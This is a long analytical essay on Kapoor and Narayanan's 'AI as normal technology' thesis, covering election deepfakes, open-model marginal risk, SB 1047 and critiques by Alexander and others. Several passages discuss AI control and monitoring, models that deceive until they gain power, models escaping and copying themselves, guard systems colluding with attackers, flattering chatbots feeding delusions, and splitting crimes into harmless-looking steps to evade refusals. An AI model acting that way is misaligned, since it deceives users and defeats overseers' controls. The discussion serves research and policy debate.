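Kapoor and Narayanan tested their forecast in December 2024 in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content during that year's elections around the world, and judged whether someone had meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, chatbot errors that nobody intended, or a speech that a candidate openly used AI to translate.

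Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. The most common non-deceptive use was campaigning, and 19 of those 22 cases were apparently meant to improve campaign material. In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read out. Of the other 39 cases, 35 were attempts to mislead people about politics and four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. An earlier version of the essay said that most of the uses were not deceptive, and Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this to half.

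They then estimated that each of the 39 deceptions would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. They also cited counts of "cheap fakes", which are real recordings that someone has cut, slowed down or put in a false context. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found seven times as many of these as AI fakes in its collection of US election misinformation, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1.

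Kapoor and Narayanan attributed the result to demand. People look for material that fits their beliefs and are not very critical of its quality, so a crude fake satisfies them as well as a polished one. More fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans and seldom persuade anyone else. They thought this explanation applied best to polarized countries with close races, where both sides already reach most of their voters.

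The study is good evidence that AI did not give political liars a new ability, but weaker evidence about how much deception took place. The database contains only fakes that somebody noticed, and the most successful ones are the least likely to be in it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that many entries might be missing, and noted that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries over a longer period. That list is also short, but it too depends on detection. Machine-written text is probably the largest gap, since a comment under a news story carries few signs of who or what wrote it.

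The cost estimates are also for one fake at a time, whereas Marcus had worried about volume. If a fake costs $300 to make by hand, a thousand variations cost $300,000, and a model can produce them for very little. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that there is no demand for the other 999. The speed of AI is harder to dismiss, because Kramer had his recording 76 minutes after sending the script, and a hired impersonator might have taken longer or refused. The study also didn't measure how many people saw the fakes or changed their vote because of them, so its conclusion that AI misinformation had little effect relies on the absence of reports to the contrary.

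### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Later research mostly agreed that deceptive deepfakes had been rarer than expected, but not on why. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their AI use obvious or use it to promote their own side, because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The paper contrasted this with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including Kapoor and Narayanan's. The difference matters for forecasting because distribution will probably stay expensive, while fear of embarrassment can fade quickly once a few campaigns use AI without consequences.

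Something like that seems to have happened in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that campaigns and their allies spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting such ads as in the 2024 cycle, which puts the 2024 total at roughly $60,000. More than 80 percent of the ads came from Republican campaigns and their allies, which used AI to show opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Political Wire in *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that over 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably have coded many of these as deceptive.

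The midterms undermine any impression from 2024 that AI would stay marginal in politics, but they fit the argument about distribution rather well. By mid-October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. That averages more than $600,000 per ad, nearly all of which must have paid for an audience, since making a short AI video costs a tiny fraction of that. The money also came from established domestic campaigns, whereas Marcus had mainly feared floods of anonymous text from abroad. He was wrong about 2024 but partly right about the trend. These figures don't show whether the ads changed votes.

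### The marginal-risk framework

When Kapoor and Narayanan asked what a deepfake would have cost without AI, they were applying a method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper they had published in February 2024 with Bommasani and 22 others. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots and image generators. The paper covers open-weight models, whose developers can't see how people use them and whose users can remove the safety training.

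The authors argued that the right measure of danger is marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An open model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They set out six steps for estimating marginal risk and worked through two examples, one of which was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent.

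| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for non-consensual sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happened without open models? | A good deal; people used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women |
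| 3. Existing defenses | What already limits the harm? | Platforms can remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary computers and has spread widely |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, after which non-experts can use it; open models had already produced vast numbers of such images |
| 5. Ease of new defenses | Can society adapt? | Recalling the models is not feasible; acting against specially adapted models and against distribution is |
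| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What might change the answer? | Released models will stay in misuse even if later ones are safer, and offenders can move to encrypted or anonymous sites |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk for this misuse was considerable and that defending against it looked hard. They judged the marginal risk low for their other example, software that searches for security flaws, because such tools had existed for years and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgment rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

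They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong. The six studies had not shown that open models added risk, but that did not prove the models added none. Readers who wanted to defend open release could easily miss this distinction.

The framework has limits, several of which are stated in the paper. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it can't determine whether a company should release a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and the paper explicitly excludes AI takeover. If analysts compare each new model only with what is already available, a long series of releases could add a large risk in total even though each adds only a small one. Comparing the latest model with the world of several years earlier would avoid this, but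 the longer the interval, the harder it is to say which harms the models caused.

### LeCun's case for open weights

In the Senate, LeCun had argued for open models mainly because he did not want a few companies to control the AI assistants that everyone would use. Kapoor and colleagues supported much of this argument. They listed the spread of decision-making power first among the benefits of open models, since otherwise a handful of developers alone decide what a model may say. The other benefits they listed were innovation, scientific research, transparency and competition. Joelle Pineau, a co-author, worked at Meta.

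They were more cautious than LeCun about the extent of these benefits. Researchers often need a model's training data as well as its weights, and companies that release the weights seldom have to release the data. Open models might increase competition among companies that build applications, but were unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply computing power and specialized chips.

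The paper also contradicts what LeCun told the senators, that the harm from open models had not materialized, at least if he meant it broadly. Five months after he said this, Kapoor and colleagues reported that people had been using open image models for two years to make sexual pictures of real women and girls on a large scale. LeCun could reply that he was talking about language models, but his opponents could reply that people can also adapt open language models and run them privately, which is what made the abuse possible with image models. Open weights can still be justified if their benefits are large enough, but their defenders have to weigh those benefits against the harm to these victims.

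### Probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy

By mid-2024 some advocates of regulation were citing numerical estimates of existential risk. A person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe was known informally as their p(doom). Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15 percent. In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such figures.

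They considered three ways a forecaster could justify a probability. An insurer uses past cases, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a rate. An astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median professional-grade forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Few participants had changed their minds after months of paid debate.

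A forecaster's track record can't settle who is right either, as Narayanan and Kapoor showed with a calculation. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor ε, here 1 percent, so G badly exaggerates very rare dangers. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor. On those events, the forecasters' logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy, differ by an amount of order ε, so F's average advantage over all events is of order ε². Chance gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts is uncertain by about √(0.1/N). Getting that uncertainty below ε² takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or about a hundred million. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion. A forecaster who says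 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose measures that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, an approach they later developed and called resilience. They also questioned whether a government could fairly ask people to give up open models because of a speculative danger. A reader objected below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor could not be confident that restrictions were unnecessary, or that restrictions would make extinction more likely, as the essay also asserted.

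The objection seems right about that last assertion, for which they promised arguments in a later essay. Their reply to the rest was that the burden of proof falls on those who want the state to limit people's freedom. That is a political principle, and some people start from the opposite one. Marcus, for example, told the Senate in 2023 that companies should have to show that a product is safe before selling it.

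### Senate Bill 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, made this disagreement practical. It would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had failed to take proper precautions. According to VentureBeat, it covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Kapoor and colleagues had put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million, so the bill would have exempted those models and anything a university was likely to build, but not much larger successors. Liability is difficult for a company that gives away such a model because it cannot monitor how others use the copies or withdraw them.

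Amendments in August 2024 weakened the bill considerably. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus listed the changes. The state's attorney general could no longer sue a negligent company before a catastrophe, no new agency would check compliance, and developers would not have to certify their safety tests under penalty of perjury. Developers had only to take "reasonable care", where the earlier text had required reasonable assurance that a model would not do harm. Marcus still supported the bill because he thought the prospect of liability would make companies think harder about safety, and he valued its whistleblower protections. He also feared that a defeat would persuade everyone that the technology industry always wins.

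Marcus called the bill too narrow because it dealt mainly with disasters that caused more than half a billion dollars of damage. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Californian congresswoman who opposed the bill because it neglected misinformation, discrimination and sexual deepfakes in favor of hypothetical existential risks. Marcus had some sympathy with this version of the distraction claim, but he wanted the bill to pass and further laws to cover those subjects.

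More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, warning of biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Hinton endorsed their letter. In September, LeCun attacked the bill's supporters, and VentureBeat quoted him as saying that they had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, because they were inexperienced and overestimated their employers' lead. If he was right about how quickly AI would advance, the bill would have imposed costs for no benefit, but he did not address what a developer should owe the victims if he was wrong. Liability under the amended bill depended mostly on a disaster happening, so a company that shared his confidence had less to fear from the bill than one that did not, apart from the expense of taking precautions and defending lawsuits.

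Narayanan and Kapoor's July essay did not mention the bill, so their view of it has to be inferred. Their arguments count against any law that is justified by a probability of extinction or that discourages open release. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposed the bill, complained that it regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise prefer to place defenses where people use AI. Some of the bill's provisions would be consistent with their arguments, however. Protecting whistleblowers is useful whether or not AI threatens humanity, and most manufacturers already have a legal duty of reasonable care. Marcus quoted Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, who thought the bill largely clarified duties that AI developers already had.

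Doubting that AI would cause human extinction therefore did not determine a skeptic's position on the bill. A person can think a catastrophe causing half a billion dollars in damage is likely and still find extinction absurd. Marcus thought existing systems were unreliable and their makers untrustworthy, which is enough to justify liability. LeCun trusted engineers and feared concentrated control of AI more than misuse, so he considered burdens on open research the greater danger. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted evidence that a model added harm before the state restricted it, and by early 2024 they had found such evidence for sexual imagery but not for most other kinds of misuse.

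The elections did little to settle the disagreement over the bill. They counted against Marcus's forecast, but the bill was not about misinformation, and a quiet year for deepfakes is almost no evidence about the chance of a major cyberattack. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, writing that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. Because of the veto, nobody could test Marcus's prediction that Californian AI companies would carry on much as before under the law, or the opposing prediction that it would stifle open models.

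## AI as normal technology, 2025

The fight over Senate Bill 1047 brought scattered doubters of catastrophic AI risk together into a loose group. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that AI safety advocates had a much older body of thought to draw on, and they set out to give the skeptics a firmer one. They presented "AI as normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The theory helps interpret the incident record because it implies which harms should be common, which should be rare, and who should be able to stop them.

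### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from research to social effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and wider diffusion may require new laws, new habits and changes in how companies are organized. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gave an example from programming: language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters.

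Each stage takes time, however fast the previous one was. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, because the savings came only when owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same path, although it looks faster. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In their September 2025 guide to the theory, they added that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

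Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether they would commit a crime or mistreat a child, and most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. The example supports their point about testing better than their point about caution, because many hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers measured its errors.

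AI systems also improve more slowly when practice is dangerous. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential uses of AI to resemble driving more than chess.

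### Control without superhuman overseers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether people can control an AI system depends mainly on its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Many people who fear superintelligence assume instead that a less intelligent overseer can't control a more intelligent system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that growing capability could give AI systems more power, and that more power could lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep more capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will be benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent systems from gaining that power by limiting what they can reach and do, however capable they are.

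Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an overseer doesn't need to match an AI system's abilities. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools handle whatever must happen faster than a person can react, while people control the plant as a whole. Engineers can make an AI agent's actions reversible, prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system supervise a more capable one. Auditors can test a system before its release, and monitors can call in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such oversight to make up a growing share of human work.

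"AI as Normal Technology" rejects the stricter rule that a person should approve every action an AI takes. It argues that either the person would start approving everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. The point about rivals is a significant concession, because a rival could also save money by skimping on audits and monitoring. The paper answers that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, which is plausible when the errors harm paying customers but less so when they harm people who aren't customers.

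"AI as Normal Technology" bases its confidence in these controls partly on a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters because a system that could talk its overseers into anything would defeat many of the controls.

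### What each kind of risk should look like

Narayanan and Kapoor say developers and deployers should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They expect market pressure to provide much of the incentive and regulation to fill the gaps. They admit this could fail if one company became too large. If its agent ran on almost every consumer device, a single fault could destroy data everywhere, and the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the loss.

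Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as a competition in which companies or countries deploy AI with inadequate oversight because they fear falling behind. They note that steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines all neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, though, and the fourth, Tesla, was still selling cars while it faced lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. Companies raced to build more absorbing feeds and regulators did little, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Chatbots that talk to people in distress seem closer to social media than to cars in this respect, as the dispute over the Belgian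 suicide suggests.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives another reason why training a model to refuse bad requests can't be the main defense against misuse. An attacker can divide a crime into harmless-looking steps, such as collecting public profiles and drafting a friendly email, without showing the model the plan that connects them. The paper proposes stopping bioterrorists where they buy materials, and hackers by finding software flaws first. Google, for example, has added language models to tools that bombard open-source programs with unusual inputs to expose bugs. The paper argues that such tools generally favor defenders, who can scan their own systems before anybody attacks, as long as the current balance between attack and defense holds.

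Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger. They argue that a faulty system would fail at small jobs first. This argument applies better to clumsy systems than to deceptive ones, because a system that deliberately behaves well until it has gained power would pass the early tests. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem. They say that defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internal workings, and can fall back on the outside defenses that work against misuse.

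Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic risks, which also include mass surveillance, matter most because they arise when people use AI to pursue their own interests. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that smaller harms could accumulate into an existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this unlikely, though they regard the harms as extremely serious.

They did not write out what record of incidents to expect, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

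| Risk | Record to expect if they are right | Record that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Frequent failures in cheap consumer products, fewer in regulated fields, and repairs afterwards | Companies repeat serious failures without losing customers or paying penalties |
| Arms races | Corner-cutting in particular industries until regulators act | Careless deployment in many high-stakes fields before regulators can respond |
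| Misuse | Familiar crimes carried out with AI, and defenders who adapt | Attackers pull ahead even where defenders have equally good AI |
| Misalignment | Strange behavior in tests and minor tasks, which developers catch and correct | Serious harm from a system that had passed its tests, or that nobody had deployed |
| Systemic harm | Slow, widespread damage that is hard to trace to one system | Most of the damage comes from AI systems acting against their users' wishes |

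Narayanan and Kapoor caution that the AI Incident Database reflects journalists' choices about what is worth covering.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor take their policy of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who distinguished four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution operate before anyone is harmed, and liability operates afterwards. Resilience combines action before and after harm, by preparing early so that society can absorb a shock and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience for AI should make harm both less severe and less likely when something changes suddenly, for example when thieves steal a powerful model.

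Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be useful whether or not superintelligence is possible. They want governments to protect the press and labor markets, hire technical staff, fund research on risks and require companies to report failures. They also want early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software makers to use AI defensively. Their more contentious proposals are releasing open-weight models, promoting competition and dividing authority among several regulators. These would help if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit they might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, which a government can do with competition policy and regulators but not with open-weight models that have already been released.

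Nonproliferation, the opposite policy, tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licenses or bans on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think it would make the world more fragile. If thousands of products relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

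Scott Alexander objected to this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in the summer of 2025. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own research and becomes superintelligent. He asked whether a government could cut off terrorists' money more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both sides have a point, because they have different threats in mind. Concentration helps a government stop a culprit it has identified, while variety limits the damage from a flaw nobody knew about. Alexander also denied wanting to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, since he expected the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

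### The vindications they refused

Some users who were disappointed by GPT-5 in August 2025 took it as evidence that AI was normal after all. In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Max Read quoted a popular Reddit comment from a user who now felt much less concerned about a coming singularity. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reported that Marcus had called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The article suggested that critics like him were starting to look moderate.

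Narayanan and Kapoor did not count the disappointment over GPT-5 as support for their view, since their case does not depend on AI being weak. They also accepted that an impressive breakthrough should not count against them. They thought GPT-5 succeeded in one respect, because it chose automatically when to use a "thinking" model and so led many more people to use a capability they had been ignoring. The disappointment was stronger evidence for the view of Marcus, whose doubts are about the technology itself.

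They also objected to readers who took "normal" to mean mundane. Cars and social media were normal technologies in their sense, and both changed society in ways nobody could have predicted from the engineering. They cited "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a flattering chatbot appear to feed a person's delusions, as a harm that had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. Their view is therefore compatible with both a new and disturbing kind of incident and a year with few incidents.

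The theory that AI is a normal technology is open to the complaint that nothing could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor said that many readers found it almost tautological. In their view, anyone who accepts that AI affects society through a long chain of human decisions already agrees with them. They thought it worth stating because people who expect superintelligence don't accept it. They also separated the economic argument, that better models can't remove the barriers to adoption, from the safety argument, that people can control AI without first solving alignment. A reader could accept either argument without the other, and slow adoption by businesses is poor evidence that AI is safe.

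### Small harms first

Narayanan was more specific about what would change his mind in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They discussed why he expected to have enough warning of serious danger. His answer amounts to a continuity hypothesis, that dangerous abilities will first appear in weaker forms and produce small harms or measurable signs before they can cause a catastrophe. He compared the defenses that people build against weak models to an immune system. If governments prevented all proliferation until the policy failed, the first freely available model that society encountered would already be very strong.

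He gave three reasons for the hypothesis. He thought progress was continuous by default, and that researchers could make it more so by measuring the right things. He also said that without the assumption, policy would be in a very bad place, because the argument for drastic measures would have the same structure as an argument for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow. Only the first two reasons bear on whether the hypothesis is true, since the third is about how inconvenient it would be if the hypothesis were false.

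Cotra's main worry was that AI companies might use their best systems mostly to speed up their own research. The outside world would then see modest products for years, followed by a sudden jump. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed that much of the necessary learning has to happen in real use. But he agreed that it would be very strong evidence against him if companies were found to be letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. He named several other observations that would shift his views:

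- attackers gaining an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity as AI improves;
- a general-purpose assistant, available by 2025 or 2026, that could reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation;
- an agent that was reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell;
- a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that a company had developed almost entirely in the laboratory.

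These conditions make the view much easier to test than the September guide suggests. Most of them concern capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's claim that a breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of the theory. The two are consistent only if "breakthrough" refers to new models and benchmark scores, while the conditions describe capabilities that have already overcome the usual obstacles to practical use.

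Cotra pressed him with a hypothetical trial in which AI enabled ordinary high school students to make smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have revealed the danger, and he preferred to control the materials. But he could imagine supporting some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and no comparable open model existed. He also said that developers should assume every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety never depends on its being unable to. This advice is prudent but fits poorly with the guide's claim that risks arise when somebody deploys AI, not while a company is developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the problem after the agent break-ins of 2026.

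### Common ground with AI 2027

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, had brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, act alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if a company developed and deployed such systems within a decade.

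This agreement greatly limits what the incident record can show. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, so they too expected fraud, chatbot failures and gradual adoption between 2023 and 2025.

Some of their shared forecasts soon looked doubtful. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in May 2026, an OpenAI model had already disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Larger mathematical results followed later that year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics doesn't require experiments on people or organizations, which they expect to cause the real delays. They also shared the forecasts that AI would match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that it might still sometimes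 fail to book a simple flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

The two sides also agreed that alignment remained unsolved and that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests would miss. They therefore agreed that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical infrastructure. This was consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view, since they had always wanted controls that work without alignment, but it weakens their April argument that bad systems would fail early.

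Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that very rapid, secret AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic. They still doubted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research, would produce superintelligence, because they think the main limits on AI are external. They had acknowledged in a footnote to the September guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement succeeded.

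### Is AI slow to spread?

Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project first addressed the evidence for slow adoption. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace. He cited the social network X, which that July had released an update of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler", taken it down, and soon restored it. He also cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

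Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a different survey, in which the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys probably asked about different things, since their figures are so far apart. Even if the lower figure is right, this medical use spread without the long institutional testing the theory leads one to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor considered it a sensible use, since even an unreliable tool can help a doctor notice a mistake.

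Alexander's better argument was that hours of use are a poor measure of consequences. Several media outlets had suggested that the White House used a chatbot to calculate its 2025 tariffs, which the government denied. If it did, a single session would have affected the world economy while barely adding to the share of working hours spent on AI. He also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces are among the users most likely to accept risks to stay ahead of a rival.

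He disputed the idea of a speed limit on learning by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If self-driving cars have taken so long to develop because current methods need so much data, better methods could shorten the process. Narayanan and Kapoor had offered no reason why AI must always learn less efficiently than people. But even if AI learned as efficiently as people, part of their case would still hold, because insurers and regulators would have to accept a car that learned to drive in a week.

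The 2026 critic disputed a narrower claim. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that general AI methods had never come close to replacing the hand-written code in actual products. By May 2026, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, AI had written about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. The critic is right that this stage of the chain had become much faster, but that doesn't show that the later stages will speed up too. The critic granted that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, though even a slow change can be unprecedented.

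### Is there a ceiling near human ability?

Alexander found the attack on the concept of intelligence unhelpful. He wrote that nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about both. He saw no reason to think the best people had already reached the limits of forecasting or persuasion, since new methods had repeatedly raised the human record. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point that people improve by using tools, including AI. They expected skilled teams with modest software to stay near the limit in forecasting because it does not reward enormous amounts of calculation as chess does.

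The 2026 critic saw a risk that the comparison would be settled by definition, because AI can never be ahead if every improvement in it also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. Chess shows that a person using a computer can lose their advantage over the computer alone. For years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer playing together could beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed decides the outcome. The critic answered that predicting the shapes of proteins is not a contest of speed, and that accuracy rose from about 40 percent to about 90 percent with DeepMind's AlphaFold. This is a good counterexample to the claim that AI has a general ceiling near human ability, although Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for a few exceptions and made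 firm predictions only about forecasting and persuasion.

On forecasting, the critic cited a projection that language models would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The prediction was that AI would fail to outperform trained teams by a meaningful margin, so a clear and lasting lead would refute it, but equality would not. On persuasion, the critic cited suicides linked to chatbots and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, won most debates against people. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests in which people risk little by changing their minds. The suicides are more relevant because lives were at stake. They suggest that a chatbot can influence someone in distress, but not that it is more persuasive than a skilled and malicious person.

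### Control and speculative risk

Alexander accepted that control without alignment could work for AI of roughly human ability and might buy time, but he doubted it would hold against much more capable AI. He wrote that passwords and spam filters are adequate against ordinary criminals, but that an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. Defensive AI has the same weakness, because the systems guarding a network might also be misaligned and cooperate with the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply depends on their view that AI will not become that much more capable than people assisted by AI, so this disagreement can't be settled separately from the one about capability ceilings.

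Alexander also rejected Narayanan and Kapoor's separate category of speculative risk. They had contrasted catastrophic misalignment with nuclear war, whose probability they thought reflected real chance. But forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. Alexander conceded that AI was the harder case but called the difference one of degree. He compared the reasoning to early March 2020, when some commentators played down the new coronavirus because a pandemic would require several things that nobody had yet proved. His example shows that lack of proof is a bad reason to do nothing, but it is less useful for deciding how much to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor did propose preparations. Alexander acknowledged this when he called them about 75 percent allies,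 and he supported their proposals on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting.

"AI as Normal Technology" discusses bioterrorism and proposes controlling the materials, though a 2026 critic thought it concentrated on rogue AI and neglected biological weapons. A model needs no goals of its own to contribute to a biological attack; it only has to lower the skill required. The disagreement is over whether controlling materials would be enough once many more people had the knowledge, and past incidents of phishing and deepfakes don't help answer that. The continuity hypothesis, that small incidents will precede large ones, is least reassuring here because a first successful attack with an engineered pathogen might not be small.

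### AI as a social technology

Several sympathetic readers objected mainly to the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in June 2025, supported the argument but thought the word implied that AI fails in familiar ways. For about a day that May, Grok had answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a kind of failure not seen in cars or telephones. Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

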